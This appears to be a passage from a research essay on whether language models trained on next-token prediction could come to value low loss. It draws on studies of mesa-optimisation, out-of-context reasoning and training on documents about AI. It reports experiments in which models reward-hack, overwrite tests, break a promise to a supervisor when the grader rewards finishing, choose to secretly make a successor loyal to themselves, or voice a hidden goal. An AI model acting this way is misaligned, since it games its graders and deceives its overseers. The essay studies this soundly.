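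In that study, the network was trained on the task it later had to perform. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, moved closer to language modelling by training networks to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest version, each element was a list of numbers, produced by applying a fixed matrix to the previous element and adding noise. Every sequence had its own random matrix, so the network could not store the rule in its weights and had to work it out from the sequence.

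The first layers learned to put each element together with the one before it. This gave the later layers a small training set made from the text so far, in which each element was a question and its successor was the answer. The later layers then fitted a rule Φ to these pairs by reducing

*L*<sub>*t*</sub>(Φ) = Σ ½‖*s*<sub>*t*′+1</sub> − Φ*s*<sub>*t*′</sub>‖²,

where the sum runs over the elements seen so far. A network with one simplified attention layer did this almost exactly by one step of gradient descent. For standard transformers the evidence is less direct, but the error of a seven-layer network fell with the length of the sequence in almost the same way as the error after seven steps of the researchers' theoretical algorithm. They call the inner process a mesa-optimiser, following Hubinger and colleagues.

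### Whether language models learn this way

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that such results show what a transformer can do, not what a language model does. They object that the weights worked out by hand in the 2022 paper are almost entirely zeros, more than 99.99% in some parts if scaled to the size of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, while real models have far fewer weights close to zero. The step size in that solution also depends on the number of examples, with no explanation of how a network would obtain that number.

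Shen and colleagues' main argument is that a gradient step on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas a language model's predictions depend on the order of the examples in its input. They confirmed this sensitivity to order in LLaMA-7B by giving it eight labelled news stories in ten different orders. They also found that training the model on examples by gradient descent changed its predictions differently from putting the same examples in its input. They conclude that the equivalence between the two remains an open hypothesis.

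The 2023 experiments answer part of this criticism, since those networks learned only from predicting the next element. They also suggest one way an inner learner could be sensitive to order. The researchers gave their trained networks a new task, in which unrelated questions alternated with their answers. The first layers still paired every element with the next one, so they also treated each answer as a question and the question after it as its answer. Reordering the examples would change these false pairs and therefore the rule the network learned. But real text is far more complicated than these sequences, and von Oswald and colleagues say more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

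Researchers also disagree about the exact procedure. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which takes account of the curvature of the error as well as its slope and so needs fewer steps. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples by kernel gradient descent, in which predictions depend on how similar a new case is to earlier ones. These differences matter little to the question of what a predictor values, because a second-order method and plain gradient descent can both reduce the same error.

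Induction heads are another possible explanation of in-context learning. They develop in small transformers, where they find an earlier passage similar to the current one and predict whatever followed it. This works well for repeated phrases and doesn't involve fitting a rule or reducing an error. A language model might use induction heads for some texts and something closer to gradient descent for others. If so, only part of its in-context learning would have an objective.

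### What the inner learner aims at

Where a predictor has an inner objective, it is very similar to low loss, much more so than human drives are to fitness. The networks in the 2023 study were trained on squared error on the next element, and their later layers reduced squared error on the elements they had already seen.

An inner learner can still reduce its past error without reducing its future error, as happened in the task with alternating questions and answers. Treating each element as the answer to the one before had worked on every training sequence. On the new task it made the network's predictions worse, and for a while the network's error rose as it saw more examples. The inner learner kept fitting consecutive pairs, a proxy that had been useful in training, even though fitting them no longer led to the lowest loss.

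But an inner objective in this sense falls well short of valuing low loss. The inner learner adjusts its rule to fit the text. It does not compare possible texts and favour the ones its rule would fit best, so at a fork between original prose and a legal notice, nothing in its objective favours the notice. The network may not even calculate the objective's value. In the example with two pairs of numbers, the attention layer reached its answer without calculating an error, just as the update after "harbour" did not use the figure of 1.39 nats. A fixed sequence of gradient steps therefore only loosely meets Hubinger and colleagues' strict standard for an optimiser.

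The inner learning also lacks two features that Pope considers important in the human case. One is the enormous amount of learning between steps of the outer process. In the training run by Ma and colleagues, the program adjusted the weights after each 1,024-token stretch of text. Even a million-token text would allow only about a million steps of inner learning, compared with the 1.2 billion that Pope estimates for a human generation.

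Evolution also could not intervene in what a person was learning, but backpropagation works back through a predictor's inner learning and corrects it wherever it leads to a worse prediction. One commenter on Pope's post suggested that a very long chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before answering, might recreate the two levels of evolution. Another replied that training can respond to the contents of the reasoning, whereas evolution could not record an animal's experiences in its offspring's genome.

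After training, nothing corrects the inner learner, and what it learns from a text disappears when the text ends. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that the models then available could accumulate knowledge only within a single context or through further training. Developers can remove this limit by continuing to adjust the weights while a model is in use, which researchers call test-time training or continual learning, depending on how long the changes last. If the updates still reduce next-token loss on incoming text, they extend the training run without creating a second level, and Byrnes's comparison with a human lifetime becomes closer.

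It could, however, mean that the text is no longer fixed, because a model that keeps learning from conversations learns from text that its earlier answers influenced. As in the share-price example, the updates themselves would not reward the model for having made that text predictable, but a process that compared whole models might.

### Selection among whole models

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they will meet later. In their simplest test, a predictor repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with a mean of zero. Guessing zero for both minimizes the expected squared error at the current step, but guessing more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the randomness from the other at the next step. If both normally have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5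 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by 1 at the next step.

Ordinary gradient descent almost never led to the high guess, because each update depended only on the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With this addition, large populations often learned the high guess, although success was still measured by squared error. Larger populations and more frequent selection both made this more likely.

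A second test gave similar results. An agent chose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. Gradient-based agents that learned only from the immediate reward defected, while agents under population-based training often cooperated. Q-learning agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, without any outer selection. They tended to repeat their previous choice, so the reward for cooperating often arrived when they were cooperating again, and they credited the later choice instead of the earlier one. A predictor learning from fixed text cannot misassign credit in this way.

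The predictor in the first test consisted of two adjustable numbers, so it had no values. Selection among whole learners can therefore produce a learner that influences its data without wanting low loss. If a language model steered towards predictable text, we would need to know how its developers had selected it before treating the steering as evidence of its values.

Developers select among models by comparing designs, learning rates and mixtures of text and keeping what works, but this selection is much weaker than population-based training. Picking the best of 64 candidates provides only six bits of information. Developers also make many of these choices using small models. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing or less. This kind of selection usually preserves a set of design choices, and the large model then starts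 from random weights, whereas population-based training preserves the weights themselves.

The measure that developers use to compare predictors matters even more. If they use loss on a fixed collection of text, no predictor can gain by influencing the text, so a loss-valuing predictor would have no advantage over a data-modelling one. If they compare finished products by popularity or profit, low loss would be at best a proxy for what they select, as sweetness was for nourishment.

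Models also influence the text that later models learn from, since people publish a great deal of what chatbots write. A model that made the web more predictable would lower the loss of its own successors, but also that of every rival's successors. Krueger and colleagues used a similar effect as a remedy. They moved learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner made the data easier, the next learner in that copy benefited instead. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without outer selection, except in some small populations with very frequent selection.

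The remedy failed in a simulation of a news recommender, where showing people an article increased their interest in similar articles. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but also made users' interests change faster and further. A company that trained each of its models on that model's own users, and kept whichever predicted them best, would come much closer to this situation than one that trained on the public web. So would a company that chose between share-price models by their live results. It would keep the model that announces a 95% chance of a fall over the one that announces 40%, because the first has a lower loss, even if neither model had any preference about prices.

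## Training text that describes the objective

Our distant ancestors could not have wanted inclusive fitness for its own sake, because nobody had thought of it yet. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even if the genome had somehow supplied the idea, a child would have seen no reason to avoid stubbing a toe until they worked out that doing so slightly lowers their chance of having offspring twenty years later.

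A predictor's training text can describe its training objective. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), for example, gives the formula for next-token loss and the code that computes it in nanoGPT, a small public program for training language models. Some texts also attribute a desire to the network. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), a paper about how language models write programs, describes a model's "implicit preference" as minimising next-token loss. A large network trained to predict papers like these will probably learn what next-token loss is. This knowledge removes one obstacle to the network valuing low loss, but prediction training would still have to turn the knowledge into a goal.

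### Building the objective in, or pointing to it

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways for a training objective to get into a system that already pursues goals. The direct way, which they call internalisation, is for updates to gradually change the system's own goal until it matches the objective. Their maze agent, for example, might head for red things because every door in training was red. If its training also included mazes with blue doors, repeated corrections could change its goal to reaching doors. The agent would need no description of its reward, and might have no concept of reward.

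A model should internalise simple objectives most easily. If training reaches goals with short descriptions more easily, then ruling out every shorter alternative gets exponentially harder as the objective's description gets longer. Next-token loss has a very short description. But fixed text contains no examples that distinguish a model that wants low loss from one that only predicts text, just as CoinRun levels with the coin always on the right don't distinguish seeking the coin from moving right.

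The alternative is modelling, in which the system learns about the objective as a fact about the world. Learning this does not by itself change the system's goals. Training might then change a goal so that it refers to the objective the system has learned about, much as a contract can set a price "at the official exchange rate" without stating the rate. This is possible only if the system already has a concept of the objective. Our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, but a predictor can learn about its objective from training text that describes it.

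Even with the concept of next-token loss, a predictor could only have minimizing it as a goal if it had machinery that chooses outputs according to a goal. It would also need to connect the formula with its own outputs, not just with language models in general. And making that connection would have to lower its loss, or be a by-product of something that did.

Hubinger and colleagues think training could produce the kind of deception that Carlsmith calls scheming instead of pointing, because training does little to replace the goal of a system that already scores well. This deception requires a goal that extends across weight updates, and they think such goals are most plausible where the training task requires planning across episodes. Next-token prediction on fixed text doesn't require that planning. If the predictor has no goals, it has a concept of loss but doesn't aim to reduce it.

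Hubinger and colleagues contrast information that enters through a system's inputs with information that updates build into the system. These two routes are harder to tell apart in a predictor than in an agent, since a predictor remembers what it has read only because updates changed its weights. However, an update on a textbook sentence about next-token loss strengthens whatever helped to predict that sentence, and does not reward the network for doing what the sentence describes.

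### Whether knowing the scoring rule lowers the loss

A human forecaster who knows the true probabilities still needs to know how a competition scores forecasts before deciding which forecast to submit. Suppose that the tokens after "The ship left the" have the true probabilities used earlier, 0.5 for "port", 0.25 for "harbour", 0.15 for "quay" and 0.10 for "dock". One possible rule sets the loss at 1 minus the probability given to the actual token. Under that rule, an honest forecast, which reports the true probabilities, loses 0.655 on average, while putting everything on "port" loses only 0.5. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest forecast has the lowest average loss, as proved earlier, and a forecaster who put everything on "port" would have an infinite loss half the time.

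A predictor has no such decision to make, because every update to its weights already reflects the logarithmic rule. Training under the other rule would have pushed its outputs towards "port", again without giving the network an explanation. Training text about logarithmic loss therefore provides a reason for what the predictor's weights already do.

Knowledge about the training data could be more useful. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland et al., 2023) suggests that a network might predict its training text slightly better if it had read how the developers assembled that text. Suppose the developers removed any document that shared 2,000 consecutive tokens with another. If a passage has matched an earlier document for 1,999 tokens, the next token must differ. A network that ignored this might give the matching token a probability of 99%. Ruling that token out would multiply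 the probability of every other token by 100 and lower the loss at that position by ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

The reduction in loss comes only once in a very long passage, and the network might learn the pattern from examples first. Berglund and colleagues leave open whether it would, but they also describe a case where examples would not help. Suppose many texts end with a code that a program computes by scrambling the text, and the program itself appears elsewhere in the training data. The network could not learn to compute the next code from any realistic number of texts and codes, so it would have to apply the program it had read.

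So next-token training can favour a network that acts on descriptions it has read. In this case, it favours using facts about the data to make better forecasts, which a predictor that models the data would also do. A description of the scoring rule does not improve forecasts comparably.

### The order of learning

If a desire for low loss had been useful early in training, it might have taken hold before better machinery developed to compete with it. But a network already predicts fairly well by the time it can follow a paper on machine learning, so the concept of loss probably arrives too late. Hubinger and colleagues give a general reason to expect this order. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given what the other parts currently do, so parts that depend on few others tend to develop first. A desire for low loss depends on a concept of loss, some way of pursuing goals and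 a link between the two.

Berglund and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on descriptions of invented chatbots. Even the smallest network learned to recall what each chatbot did, but the ability to act on the descriptions improved much more with size than recall did. A predictor might therefore be able to define next-token loss well before the definition could affect anything except its text about machine learning.

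A weakness of this argument is that early machinery is not permanent. Late in training, gradient descent can replace memorised passages with more general rules. New machinery displaces old machinery when it predicts better or takes up less of the network's capacity. A desire for low loss would have to do one of those things, and the scoring-rule example suggests that it would not predict better. Its late arrival matters mainly because it would add so little to the network's predictions.

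### Adults who learn about fitness

Soares's observation that people, such as biology students, can understand inclusive fitness without adopting it looks like direct evidence about this situation.

The comparison fails in an important way because a predictor's weights keep changing after it has learned about loss. Training could therefore strengthen a link between that concept and the predictor's outputs if the link were useful. Learning biology does not alter the genes a student passes on, and no outer process then reinforces wanting fitness in the student's brain. Carlsmith describes a closer human case, in which selection continues for a very long time among people who understand it, but nobody has observed this.

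Someone can evidently learn about an objective and keep being updated on it without adopting it as a goal, though. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a person as, on one level, a predictor of the next piece of sensory data. Its readers keep learning from their prediction errors, but probably few of them have made low prediction error a goal.

Students have an advantage over the predictor because they know that the theory of evolution applies to them and already have desires that might give them a reason to care about it. Some people, for instance, want to live as nature intended and could decide that this means having many children. A predictor might not recognise itself in a description of its objective, and it might have no desires that would give it a reason to care about that objective.

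### Recognising itself in the text

Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and use models like itself, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and knows that this information is about itself. They illustrate the last condition with an actor who wakes with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He will not look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

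A predictor could understand every paper on next-token loss and still not see itself as the system they describe. It learns to continue text by novelists, lawyers and programmers, and a paper on language models is another document written by someone else. *On the functional self of LLMs* argues that a base model has no reason to identify with any of the people or processes it has learned to predict, and that models acquire beliefs about themselves in later training.

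Berglund and colleagues thought in 2023 that base models at the level of GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness, but that training on prediction alone might eventually produce it. A network might use its own workings to predict text written by similar models more easily. It might also infer that it is a language model because that best explains the odd mixture of its data, which is mostly recent text from American websites. In the comments on *how llms are and are not myopic*, one reader doubted that a base model would ever spontaneously write that it was a language model. Another reported seeing this but was not allowed to share the outputs. That is weak evidence, and a base model could also write such a sentence just because its training text contains many transcripts of chatbots.

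Even if a predictor had situational awareness, that would not settle what it values. The formal definition of situational awareness requires a model to give the output it knows is optimal for itself. On fixed text, the optimal output is the best forecast, so a data-modelling predictor that knew exactly what it was could meet this condition without wanting anything.

### When descriptions change behaviour

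Experiments show that networks can act on descriptions seen only in training. Berglund and colleagues call this out-of-context reasoning, because the relevant information is absent from the prompt. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, such as Pangolin, which answers questions in German. They trained base models to predict descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of the seven tasks, and then asked the models to respond as each chatbot would.

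After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, answered correctly at most 6% of the time. It scored 2% before this training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 differently worded versions instead, the score rose to 17%. A harder test named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents, and the best model scored 9%. Although these scores are low, this is some of the most relevant evidence about predictors because the training was pure next-token prediction.

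The same paper also tested the effect of adding reinforcement learning. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from Meta, on the descriptions and then rewarded it for film reviews. A cheerful review earned up to 1 point, and any reply in German earned 10. The prompts were in English and named Pangolin but did not mention German. Models trained on the descriptions of Pangolin began replying in German and reached an average reward of 9.16. Control models, whose training documents left Pangolin out, never did so and levelled off at about 0.95. The descriptions had made German replies more likely, and reinforcement learning then strengthened that tendency. Afterwards the models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so their behaviour no longer depended on the description.

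*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published by Anthropic in January 2025, describes an experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. The researchers generated two large sets of text, one that described Claude as driven to maximise reward and often cheating, and another that described it as following users' intentions and never cheating. Both sets mentioned reward and machine learning about equally often, and neither contained a demonstration of cheating. The researchers continued training pretrained models on one set or the other, then tested them with a prompt that contained only honest examples.

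In the largest model of the main series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about cheating, and fell to 3.5% after training on those about a well-behaved Claude. The share of responses that included reasoning about how to get reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the documents about cheating. It also rose to 2.2% after the documents about a well-behaved Claude, probably because some of them explained that following users' intentions is the best way to maximise reward. Prediction training caused these changes, since no reinforcement learning took place between the documents and the test. One of the smaller models did not hack more after reading about hacking.

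Later training weakened the effects. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct format, a model trained on text about cheating tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for the baseline. Training closer to Anthropic's normal methods reduced the rate to zero or within error of zero, though smaller differences in flattery and reward hacking sometimes remained. In a separate experiment, models went through ordinary assistant training, which left very little reasoning about reward, and then through a task that encouraged reward hacking. Models trained earlier on text about Claude cheating began to reason about reward much more than the others. Training text can apparently influence the results of later reinforcement learning even after the text's visible effects have mostly gone.

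Both studies trained existing models on a concentrated set of documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained networks with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the AI's own goals. Some questions matched situations in the invented documents, and others came from textbooks that the researchers had kept out of those documents.

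| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the models had not just memorised the right answer to each situation. The added text about misaligned AIs had no such general effect. After identical further training as assistants, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the figures were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one trained with well-behaved examples. That further training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that companies now use to teach reasoning. Each condition was a single training run, and choosing between two written options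 is very different from acting as an agent.

These results also count against a strong form of the timing argument. Adding the invented documents only in the last 1% of base-model training changed base models' choices more than spreading them throughout training did, so late text can change how a network answers even after much of its machinery has formed. But only the network's predictions about AI assistants had to change, and its established machinery for forecasting ships and chess games did not have to be replaced.

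### Text about what the training rewards

Hu and colleagues' documents described how Claude behaves, so a model could have changed its behaviour just by matching the description. Samuel Marks and others came closer to the question about objectives in 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and his colleagues used documents to teach models what reward models prefer, and that the models then behaved in line with those preferences.

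Højmark and colleagues used the same kind of training to measure whether models follow what their grader rewards. A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's outputs. They wrote documents about what the grader rewards and checked that these did not describe models acting on this information. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped. Without this conflict, a model might have followed what the grader rewarded only because it inferred that its users wanted the same thing.

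They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
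| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. On tests of coding style, the grader's influence also grew during the run, while results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and European law, changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

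Both versions of o3 were trained on the same documents with the same next-token training, yet the difference between the columns is 16 points for the earlier version and 78 for the later one. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the change was not explained by the later version absorbing the documents better. Knowledge of an objective probably affects behaviour most in a network that reinforcement learning has already made sensitive to its score, and a predictor has had none of that training. Even for the later version, a high score may have been only a means to another goal, since the method does not distinguish this from pursuing the score for its own sake.

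### The predictor and the characters it portrays

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a different explanation of much of this evidence. It argues that a description of an AI assistant is information about a character, which the network uses to predict what that character would do. On this account, a model trained on text about Pangolin answers in German for the same reason that a novelist gives a German character German dialogue. The results of Tice and colleagues also fit, because the well-behaved AIs in the added text change the network's predictions about any AI assistant. Tice and colleagues describe their questions as measuring how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave.

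If that is right, text about next-token loss might teach a network to portray characters who want low loss without making the network want it. Marks and colleagues report something similar with another goal. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". This goal is common in stories about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training would have encouraged it. A base model trained on *Artificial or Just Artful?* could likewise continue an interview with a language model by having it confess a preference for low loss, because that would be a reasonable prediction of what the interview would say next.

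*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) turns this idea into a training method. A generator adds short first-person reflections to ordinary documents, in the voice of a persona with fixed values. Next-token training teaches the network to simulate the persona, and a later stage makes the assistant speak as that persona. The method assumes that a network can learn a character's values in detail without yet acting on them as the assistant.

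Another recent experiment is harder to explain as copying a character. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, on documents about people who use AI that differed only in the users' main motive. Models trained on documents about exploitative users suspected bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. In a game where they could send up to $10 to another player, these models sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of keeping the money, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided what to return. The shift in beliefs persisted when the researchers suppressed descriptions of how assistants behave.

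So a text can change what a model does without showing it how to behave, and it may do so without giving the model new values. An assistant that came to believe most of its users were swindlers would be suspicious of them even if it wanted the same things as before. Similarly, in the o3 results, the documents changed the model's beliefs about the grader, and its behavior changed because it was already sensitive to the grader. A new belief about loss could not change a predictor's behavior in this way if the predictor had no goals.

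Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the network has aims beyond those of the characters it plays. At one extreme, it has its own aims and plays the assistant only as a means to them. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. The experiments on documents cannot distinguish between these views, because they all examine what a model does when it speaks or chooses as an assistant or some other character. A character's desire for low loss should affect only text in which that character appears. If the predictor itself valued low loss, that could affect any of its outputs, including a story about ships that mentions no AI.

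### A test with next-token loss

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses descriptions of next-token loss in this way. Højmark and colleagues' design could be adapted as follows.

1. Take a base model that can explain next-token loss correctly, and choose texts that can continue in either an easily predicted or an unpredictable way, such as the earlier fork between a legal notice and original prose.
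2. Make two copies of the model and train each to predict invented documents about two kinds of writing session, labelled amber and blue. In one copy's documents, a program computes the model's loss on its own writing in amber sessions only. In the other copy's documents, the program does so in blue sessions only. Neither set describes what models write in either kind of session.
3. Have both copies continue the texts under an amber label, and compare the probabilities they give to the easy branch.
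4. Repeat the comparison with text that the prompt attributes to a different model.

Suppose the notice has a probability of 30% in the copy that associates amber with loss, and 10% in the other. Højmark and colleagues measure such gaps in log-odds, which here gives

ln(0.3/0.7) − ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.35.

A data-modelling predictor could also produce a gap like this if it inferred that models tend to write predictable text when their loss is being computed. The other model's text controls for this, as in the test proposed earlier for forks. The documents would also have to present the sessions as part of training, because a predictor's goal might cover only its training loss.

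Researchers would need to know that the test can detect a desire for low loss. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the intended target in most cases. The equivalent here would be a model trained to choose the easy branch whenever it believed a program was computing its loss.

The choice of base model also matters. A comment on *It's generally accepted that LLMs don't really "care about" predicting the next token* points out that recent base models were trained on so much chatbot output that they partly imitate models with further training, including their tendency to steer. Using an older collection of text would avoid this. The networks that Tice and colleagues released could allow a cheaper first comparison, since one of them was trained on very little text about AI.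 However, their filter kept basic knowledge of AI, so that network may still have learned what next-token loss is, and all of the networks may be too small, at 6.9 billion weights, to use that knowledge.

Finding no difference would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Berglund and colleagues' models could recite descriptions that they failed to act on, and Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the documents in some settings. The documents should therefore include an unrelated fact that the researchers can check, such as that all writing in amber sessions is in German. If a copy wrote German under the amber label but gave the legal notice its usual 10%, the researchers would at least know that it had connected the label with the documents.
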